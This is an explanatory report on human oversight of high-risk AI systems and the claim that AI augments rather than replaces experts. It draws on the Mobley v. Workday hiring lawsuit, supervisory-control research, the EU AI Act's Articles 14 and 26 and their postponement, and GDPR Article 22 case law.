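# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems and the claim that AI augments experts rather than replacing them

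## Human oversight and augmentation: the basic ideas

An employer advertises a job and two thousand people apply. The recruiter opens a program that compares each application with the job description and ranks the applicants from best match to worst. She starts at the top of the list and does not read all two thousand applications. More than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

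People who make, buy or regulate high-risk AI systems often give the public two assurances. The first is human oversight, which means that assigned people monitor the system and intervene when needed to reduce the risk of harm. The second is augmentation, which means that the AI helps a person do a task that the person still performs and answers for. The opposite of augmentation is replacement, in which AI does a task that a person used to do, whether or not someone checks the result.

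Workday, an American company that sells recruiting software, makes two promises in its post *Demystifying AI in Hiring*. It says the AI is there "not to replace human judgment", and two sentences later that customers "retain full control and human oversight". The first promise is about who does the work and the second is about who watches the software, though they sound the same.

Both are in dispute in a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, and according to HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination*, the court thought this supported his claim that a machine had made the decision. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court also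 found it plausible that employers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. Plausibility is a low standard that allows a case to continue without deciding what happened. Workday denies the claims. In a November 2026 court filing, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue.

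The EU AI Act has useful names for the parties in that American case, although the Act does not govern it. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as an employer, a hospital or a court. Workday is a provider and the employers are deployers. A provider can build a screen that lets the recruiter reorder the list, but only the deployer can give her the time and authority to do it. Workday's promise that customers keep oversight is therefore a claim about what happens inside more than 11,500 other organisations.

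A few legal terms depend on the same distinctions. The Act imposes strict duties on high-risk AI systems, which are safety-relevant parts of regulated products or serve a listed sensitive use such as hiring or judging. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of these systems, though the duties apply only from December 2027 and August 2028. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed uses from high-risk status because their task is narrow, preparatory or corrective, which gives providers a reason to describe their products modestly. Data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, which are decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. Professionals such as lawyers also have a duty to verify work, including AI output, before relying on it.

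### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They distinguish the two by asking whether a decision would still result if the person were removed.

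Older scales, which rank systems by how much they automate, tend to hide this difference. On a scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, a level 5 computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while a level 6 computer carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. The levels are only one step apart, but if the operator doesn't respond, the level 5 computer takes no action and the level 6 computer goes ahead.

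The human's role also depends on what one counts as the decision. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing, and out of the loop for emergency braking.

The recruiter's position is just as mixed. She is in the loop for invitations, because nobody gets an interview until she picks them. But if she stops reading at number fifty, the applicant at number 1,400 is rejected because of their place on the list, without any action from her. She could have scrolled down and moved that applicant up. This would have been an override, which is a human decision to disregard, change or reverse an AI output. She is on the loop at best for most of the two thousand applicants, but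 the employer can still truthfully say that a person makes every hiring decision.

A person can hold either position without providing oversight. Someone who must click "approve" on every output and does so without judgment is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is prepared for the job and able to intervene, and they define overseeing as an on-the-loop role. Their terminology is a proposal, not settled usage. Lawyers and engineers often use these phrases interchangeably, and some critics would drop "human in the loop" entirely.

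Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, end up close by. For them oversight never arises incidentally: an organisation has to designate people and train them. They measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. (Baum and Laux are among the co-authors, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.)

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when it is wrong, is one obstacle for any overseer. Researchers have studied it at length in experiments. A recruiter with this bias would treat position 3 as a fact about the applicant rather than the program's guess.

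### Machines as helpers: Licklider and Engelbart

The idea that computers should help people think, rather than think for them, is older than most of the software now described that way. In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of what he did during his working hours. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to getting into a position to think. He searched for information, plotted graphs, and spent hours converting other people's measurements into a comparable form, after which comparing them took seconds. He acknowledged that he had studied only himself.

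In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. He contrasted this with a trend he already saw in large automated systems, where machines had replaced most of the people and those who remained were "there more to help than to be helped". Asking whether that phrase describes the people working with a system is still a decent test of any claim that the system augments them.

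In his 1960 paper, Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, lasting perhaps ten years or five hundred, until machines outdid the brain at most things. He also predicted only that the pair would do far better than a person alone. Complementarity, as people now use the term, is a stronger condition, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Hardly anyone in 1960 needed to compare the pair with the machine alone. Once the machine is good, that comparison matters most, because it is hard to say that AI augments a person who makes its results worse.

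*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gave the idea its name. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it, and he listed attorneys among the people he had in mind. In his best-known illustration, an architect works at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect draws an excavation, puts up walls and moves the whole structure five feet. The computer shows him the view from the road and calculates that one window will throw glare at drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart counted training as a means of augmentation, along with tools, language and methods, because he wanted to improve the trained person and the equipment together.

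Engelbart's clerk never proposes a building, but the ranking program reads and sorts applications, which the recruiter used to do. Whether it augments or replaces her depends on how the task is defined. She still chooses whom to hire, now with help, but the program has taken over the sorting. Workday's *Trust by Design* defines the task broadly, saying that the company's AI cuts administrative work so that hiring teams can spend more time on judgment. That may well be true, but it assumes that deciding which applications deserve a proper look is administrative work that involves no judgment, which the applicant ranked 1,400th might dispute.

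### People as supervisors: Sheridan and Bainbridge

Research on human oversight began in engineering, in settings where a computer already ran the machinery and a person watched. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was central to this research. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation.

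The general term for this work is supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, with power plants and modern aircraft as examples. Their report came from a two-day workshop of nine experts, and parts of it still seem current. They observed that government and industry were under pressure to adopt computers simply because they were available, whether or not anyone yet knew how to design for the person in charge. They also noted that supervision reduces the operator's manual work but leaves the system dependent on the operator's decisions and vulnerable to errors in them.

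Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* explains the arrangement by analogy with a human supervisor directing a subordinate. The analogy is helpful only up to a point, because human supervisors have often done the subordinate's job themselves for years, which is how they know when something is wrong.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automation therefore leaves people the rare and hard cases, while removing the everyday practice that would have prepared them.

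Bainbridge argued that physical skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, taking over just when the plant is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often, and it develops only through use and feedback. Operators in manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no such feel. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Losing an ability by relying on a machine that exercises it is called deskilling.

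Bainbridge, citing research on vigilance, held that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company asks the operator to check a computer it installed because the computer does the job better. She called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, nobody can follow its decisions in real time, and the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

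Her remedies included a period of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems whose failures are obvious. She thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

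Bainbridge's argument seems to apply only in part to a recruiter with a ranked list. She ran no experiment of her own and argued from other people's studies of process plants and cockpits. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, unlike a list of applicants. The recruiter also has more than a few seconds to act, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her point about knowledge seems to apply much better. A recruiter who only ever reads the top fifty gets no practice at spotting strong applicants whom the program ranked low. No alarm alerts her to such a mistake, and she never finds out how those applicants would have done.

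Licklider gave people the job of handling very improbable situations, which he counted among their most important functions. Bainbridge explains why this division of work is harder in practice than it sounds.

### How the two assurances come apart

A hospital example from Gaube and colleagues shows the difference between augmentation and oversight. An AI tool marks possible bleeding on head scans, and a radiologist looks at the marks, reads the scan and makes the diagnosis. This work belongs to what they call the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's performance belong to an oversight layer around it. Augmentation is a claim about the task layer, so it can be true even if nobody works in the oversight layer. A fully staffed oversight layer also doesn't mean that anyone still works in the task layer.

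Baum and Laux describe a warehouse fleet that fits the second description. Robots navigate and pick items by themselves while a safety operator follows a dashboard and camera feeds and steps in when necessary. This may be good oversight, but it doesn't help a worker who used to pick the items.

The recruiter may be in the reverse position. She might carefully interview the top ten applicants each week but never ask why the others ranked lower. In that case the program helps her, and she still does the hiring and answers for it, but no one supervises the program. Her own reading would not be enough anyway, because a problem such as discrimination against older applicants would show up across thousands of rankings and might not be visible in any ten.

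Employers will often want the same person to do both jobs, because that person is already there. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable, but they think it creates a conflict of roles and recommend that someone independent review the aggregate patterns.

The two aims can even conflict. An overseer needs some capacity to judge that does not come from the system itself. Baum and Laux point out that a clinician who has worked for years with an AI warning system in intensive care may have absorbed its way of assessing risk, and will carry that into the decision to override it. The more closely a system helps its overseer, the less independent the overseer's check becomes. Checking properly also adds work. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by A. R. Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the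 computer as well.

What does the law require of the people who supervise these systems, and does it require less when a provider calls its product an assistant? Do these supervisors catch errors, both in experiments and in a profession such as law, which already requires its members to check for them? Do experts who work with AI perform better than experts or AI alone, while keeping the skills they need to check its output?

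## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose and equip those people. Both articles concern what the recruiter with the ranked list is able to do, but neither gives her any duties.

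Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which postponed both articles without changing their wording.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The main duty, in paragraph 1, is that providers must design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively", and many disputes about Article 14 will probably be about what that word means. Because the duty concerns design, a provider can't meet it by writing into the contract that the customer stays in control. A thorough review before launch isn't enough either, since people must be able to oversee the system while it runs.

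Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, accuracy and security. Under Article 9, on risk management, the provider first removes or reduces each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it could not eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Leaving the overseer to handle the remaining risks makes sense as engineering, but it is roughly the arrangement Bainbridge criticised.

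The aim of oversight covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a system's "intended purpose" includes the uses that the provider describes in its sales and promotional materials. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a recruiter may predictably stop reading a ranked list of applications after the first fifty. This is foreseeable misuse if the instructions require her to look at every application, but it is part of the intended purpose if the provider promises in its brochure that she will only need to read the top fifty. In both cases, the provider's oversight measures have to take account of the applicants she doesn't reach.

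Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as an on-screen warning, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a monthly audit by the personnel department. It can also do both. It could therefore leave most of the oversight work to deployers, although paragraph 1 would still require it to design a system they can oversee. The provider must identify all these measures before the system goes on sale, so an employer's oversight plan comes from a company that may know little about how the employer hires.

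### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or override its output;
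- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Ability (b) is an odd thing to require of a product because it is a state of mind. The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, including those that produce a ranked list. The provider only has to enable the recruiter to stay aware that she might trust the list too much, and she could be fully aware of this and still trust it too much. Laux and another legal scholar, Hannah Ruschemeier, have questioned whether awareness is the right target.

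Ability (c) requires knowing what the output measures, which may not be obvious from the output itself. Suppose the program gives an applicant a score of 82. This could be an estimated chance of being hired, a measure of how closely the wording of the CV matches the job description, or a position relative to the other applicants. Each reading would justify a different decision, so a recruiter who doesn't know which is right can't interpret the score.

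The power in Article 14(4)(d) is broad, since it applies "in any particular situation" and the text does not require the overseer to give reasons. But Article 14 does not oblige her to use the power or specify when she should. An overseer who never overrides the system may be negligent, or the system may be very good.

Ability (e), stopping the system in a safe state, is easier to apply to a physical machine than to a ranking program. A robot arm has an obvious safe state, which is standing still. For the ranking program, the nearest equivalent is probably to stop all automatic rejections and leave the applications unsorted until someone reads them. If the program has already sent 1,900 rejections, stopping it does not help those applicants.

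All five abilities come with the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate". This is reasonable to a point, since a tool that sorts applications for a firm of ten people doesn't need elaborate oversight. But it also lets a provider argue that its system needs only a limited version of some ability. Nobody can say yet how much a provider will be able to limit an ability on these grounds, because the duty has not started to apply.

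### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 makes human approval compulsory only for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under paragraph 5, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

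This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, though it need not be burdensome. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory introduction, allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system, and suggests that recording both verifications automatically in the system's logs could be enough. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer before giving their own, which could greatly affect how independent the second check is.

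The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most obvious users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect. A weaker protection still applies when police search after the event, for example in recorded footage. Under Article 26(10), they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output, though one officer's check would seem to satisfy this requirement.

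### What the deployer must do

*Article 26*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires deployers to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority for the job, and with "the necessary support". The Act does not define any of these. Authority presumably means that the recruiter can depart from the ranking without a manager's permission and without being penalised afterwards. The list does not mention time, although "necessary support" could include it. A recruiter with a target of two thousand applications a day lacks support in any ordinary sense.

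The Omnibus weakened the related duty on AI literacy in Article 4. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Under Article 26, by contrast, a deployer appears to be in breach if the person overseeing a high-risk system lacks the necessary competence, even if the deployer paid for training.

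Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to cover the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, its known limitations and the oversight measures the provider has identified under Article 14. Most of what a deployer knows about overseeing the system will come from this document, so a deployer given vague instructions has little to follow. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the measures, so two deployers of the same system could have quite different arrangements and both comply.

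Deployers must also monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a program that discriminated when ranking applicants might cause one even if nobody was physically hurt. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

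Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess, before first use, how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A city council that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants would have to do the assessment, but a private retailer hiring for its own shops normally would not. The European Commission announced a draft questionnaire for the assessment on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Once the Commission has finished the questionnaire, these deployers will have to use it and send the results to the authorities.

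### The ranking program under the Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also places candidate ranking under point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. A provider that sells the recruiter's program in the EU will therefore have to meet Article 14, unless the Article 6(3) exemption applies.

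The only specific feature the Act names is a stop button, and it allows an alternative. A sensible design might show the recruiter what the score measures and which parts of an application affected it. It could let her move applicants up or down and record her changes. It could also show her a few randomly chosen low-ranked applications each day, since she is unlikely to look for them. She would also need a way to switch off the ranking and see applications in the order they arrived, and a way to stop automatic rejections before they go out.

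The documentation matters as much as the interface. The provider has to explain what the program is for and how accurate it is, and should state where it performs badly, perhaps with career breaks or foreign qualifications. If the provider expects employers to audit the rankings by age or sex, it has to document this as an oversight measure before the product goes on sale. "Customers retain full control" would not be an adequate instruction because it gives the customer no specific action to take.

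The employer then has to choose people to oversee the system. The recruiter is an obvious choice to check individual applications, provided she has the training and can interview applicant number 1,400 without having to justify the decision to anyone. She probably lacks the data and statistical training to review aggregate patterns. Baum and Laux recommend an independent review of those patterns, but Article 26 does not require one.

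The employer must also make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls that data. The employer usually writes the job description, for example, and a careless one can skew the ranking of applicants. The employer must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. If it uses such a system on its own staff, for example for promotions, it must first inform those workers and their representatives.

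Some recruitment products do much more than rank candidates. Nannini and colleagues describe AI agents that also conduct a first screening by chat, book interviews and draft rejection emails. These agents plan and carry out a series of actions with less human involvement. Article 14(3) requires stronger oversight measures for more autonomous systems, but this does not necessarily mean that the recruiter must approve each rejection.

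### What the Act leaves out

Outside remote biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a person to approve any output before it takes effect. A provider can instead keep a "human on the loop", meaning a person who supervises the system, as long as that person can monitor, interpret and stop it. The Act therefore requires much less than a human making every decision, though people will often take "human oversight" to mean that.

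The Act also sets no target for how many errors the overseer should catch. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider has to state the accuracy figures in the instructions, but the Act requires no equivalent figure for the overseer. For example, neither an employer nor the provider of its hiring system has to find out what share of bad rankings the recruiters notice. The Act doesn't set a minimum time per case, a maximum number of cases per person or an expected rate of overrides either.

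Some of these gaps are defensible. A single detection rate for insulin pumps, exam marking and hiring would make little sense, and a quota for overrides would encourage people to reverse correct outputs. The Act does address results in general terms. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and an authority could reasonably ask a provider how it knows that they can. But the provider decides what evidence to offer.

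Article 99 sets maximum fines and leaves the detailed rules on penalties to member states. A provider that breaches its obligations, including those under Article 14, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Authorities can also order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market.

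Enforcement is likely to be easier when a safeguard is missing than when oversight is ineffective. An inspector can establish fairly quickly that a program has no stop function, or that an employer never assigned anyone to oversee it. It would be far harder to prove that a recruiter with a working override button and a signed training certificate could not oversee the program effectively.

### How a provider could show compliance

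The provider of the ranking program used in hiring assesses its own compliance. It decides whether its oversight measures are good enough, draws up the documentation and signs a declaration. An authority may review this later. Of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems may need an outside body to check them before sale.

Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to make this judgment less arbitrary. Once a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but most companies will want the presumption.

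The draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft, so they could describe its scope but not its contents. It had not yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were aiming to finish by the end of 2026 and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable enquiry vote.

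That target looks doubtful. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026), the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, was out. On 19 October the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the provider's internal procedures, and good procedures don't guarantee that anyone can supervise the system the provider sells. The other standards, including prEN 18229-1, were still in development.

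The secrecy of the drafting has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters especially for oversight, because whoever decides how much training or authority an overseer needs also decides much of what Article 14 means in practice.

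Commission guidelines could fill part of the gap. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. It appears not to have published these guidelines by early December 2026, although it had issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

#### The Spanish guide

AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, wrote a guide to human oversight as part of a pilot scheme with companies. It may be the most detailed official advice on Article 14 so far. The guide is not binding, and the agency plans to revise it as the standards develop. It lists 32 items of documentation, most of them for either the provider or the deployer. They range from interface manuals to a written procedure for the level of autonomy the deployer has chosen.

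AESIA's best idea is probably the "forced error" mode, a function the provider builds in to make the system produce wrong outputs on purpose, so that the deployer can check whether its staff notice. In one example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could hurt someone. However, doctors who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

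The guide goes further than the Act on human approval. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to validate. It advises against leaving people to reverse decisions afterwards, since some harm to fundamental rights is hard to undo. But AESIA acknowledges that people often can't intervene in every action when volume is high. An employer with two thousand applications faces this problem, and the guide doesn't really resolve it.

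#### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test whether oversight meets the law. The easier one is a checklist. An auditor confirms that there is a stop button, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that someone has warned her about her tendency to trust the system too much. The recruiter's employer could meet all three requirements after a one-hour online course.

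The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and correct the decisions that need correcting. For the ranking program, a tester might place twenty strong applications near the bottom of a list and count how many the recruiter finds. Researchers could also compare designs, for instance by showing explanations of the scores to only one of two groups of recruiters.

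An experiment measures something much closer to what Article 14 requires, but Langer and colleagues acknowledge its limitations. It requires people trained in empirical research, and one study may not be enough for a reliable answer. Results from hospitals may not apply to hiring. Nor is it clear whether a provider would have to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. In some cases, people also disagree about what counts as an error. Testers can count missed insulin errors, but they must choose a definition of fairness before they can count unfair rankings, and the available definitions can't all be satisfied at once.

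Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, using an experiment where the checklist gives an unclear result. This seems right, though a checklist built from the wording of Article 14 may give a clear result in just the cases where oversight is weakest. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. The Act permits experiments but does not require them, so a provider with a cheap checklist and a self-assessment to complete has little reason to run one unless the standard, a regulator or a large customer requires it.

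### When the duties apply

The original Act would have applied Articles 14 and 26 to the listed uses, including hiring, from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which delayed that date, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to its recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the delay was due to missing standards and guidance and to member states that had not yet set up enforcement authorities.

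| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines to help makers of AI in regulated products comply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace some of the Act's requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 26 and 27 apply to listed uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

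Besides moving the date, the Omnibus changed how the Act applies to AI in products. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific requirements, including Article 14, where other EU product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the warehouse robots in Baum and Laux's example come under the high-risk rules at all, the oversight duties for them will probably come from the Machinery Regulation.

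Older systems get a grace period, which could matter a great deal for hiring software. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The grace period in Article 111(2) covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer using such software would seem to be exempt from Article 26 as well.

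How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Many software companies update their products every few weeks. A new ranking model would presumably qualify and a new colour scheme would not, but many changes between those two are open to dispute. A provider that wants to stay exempt has a reason to put off improvements, including improvements to oversight. The exemption is more limited for systems meant for public authorities, for which Cooley, a law firm, lists a deadline of 2 August 2030. In the Act as adopted in 2024, older systems of this kind had to comply by that date even if their design had not changed, so it is probably not a later start date for new ones.

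## What data protection law and other countries require

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act put duties on the companies that sell and use a high-risk system, but the applicant ranked 1,400th can't use either article to make someone read the application. Data protection law is older and already applies, and it gives people a right against some decisions that machines make alone.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

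The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22(1) protects people from any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's explanatory introduction gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

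There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

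Article 22 therefore does not apply to a decision if a person takes a real part in making it. When the article does apply, a person's review of the decision afterwards, on request, is a safeguard. Employers can avoid the article by adding a person to the process, and they have a reason to add as little human work as the law will accept.

Article 22 doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On the contract exception, the guidelines accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need a machine to produce a shortlist. It is unclear whether two thousand applications would be enough.

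### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions. (Workday's defence in the *Mobley* case, that it "made none of the decisions", is much the same argument, though under American law.)

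The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a German court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that it could. The Court considered Article 22's three conditions in order.

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly, because the article covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and the introduction says a decision "may include a measure". This is wide enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
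2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed this, since SCHUFA's computers produced the score. The Court applied the condition to the score and not to what the bank did with it, so it made no difference that the bank had staff.
3. *It must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the woman significantly, even though SCHUFA never refused her anything.

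So where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the company that produces the score is already making a decision under Article 22.

The Court also reasoned that treating the score as only a preparatory step could leave the woman without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have to, because it had decided nothing. The bank might have to explain its decision, but it generally doesn't know how the score came about. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and a way of circumventing Article 22. It also held that the article is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A company in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it calculates the score.

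According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, the score became a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. Another court could find that a particular lender treats a score as one consideration among several. The judgment sets no threshold for how often staff must depart from a score before they no longer draw strongly on it, and people outside the bank probably don't know how often its staff do so.

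The ruling seems to fit the recruiter's ranked list quite well. If she only ever reads the top fifty, a rank of 1,400 leads to rejection in every case, which is stronger than the "almost all" in the ruling. But SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account and sold them, whereas a recruiting software company usually processes applications on the employer's instructions. The employer is then legally responsible for both the ranking and the rejection, so there is no gap in responsibility between two companies. The Court's broad reading of "decision" should still help the applicant, though the argument about circumvention carries less weight.

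### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know why it went against them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that showed very good credit standing and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

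The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the judgment, states the main rule that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. In the full judgment, the CJEU held that neither an algorithm alone nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For a job applicant, this might mean learning that a two-year career break lowered their ranking by 900 places.

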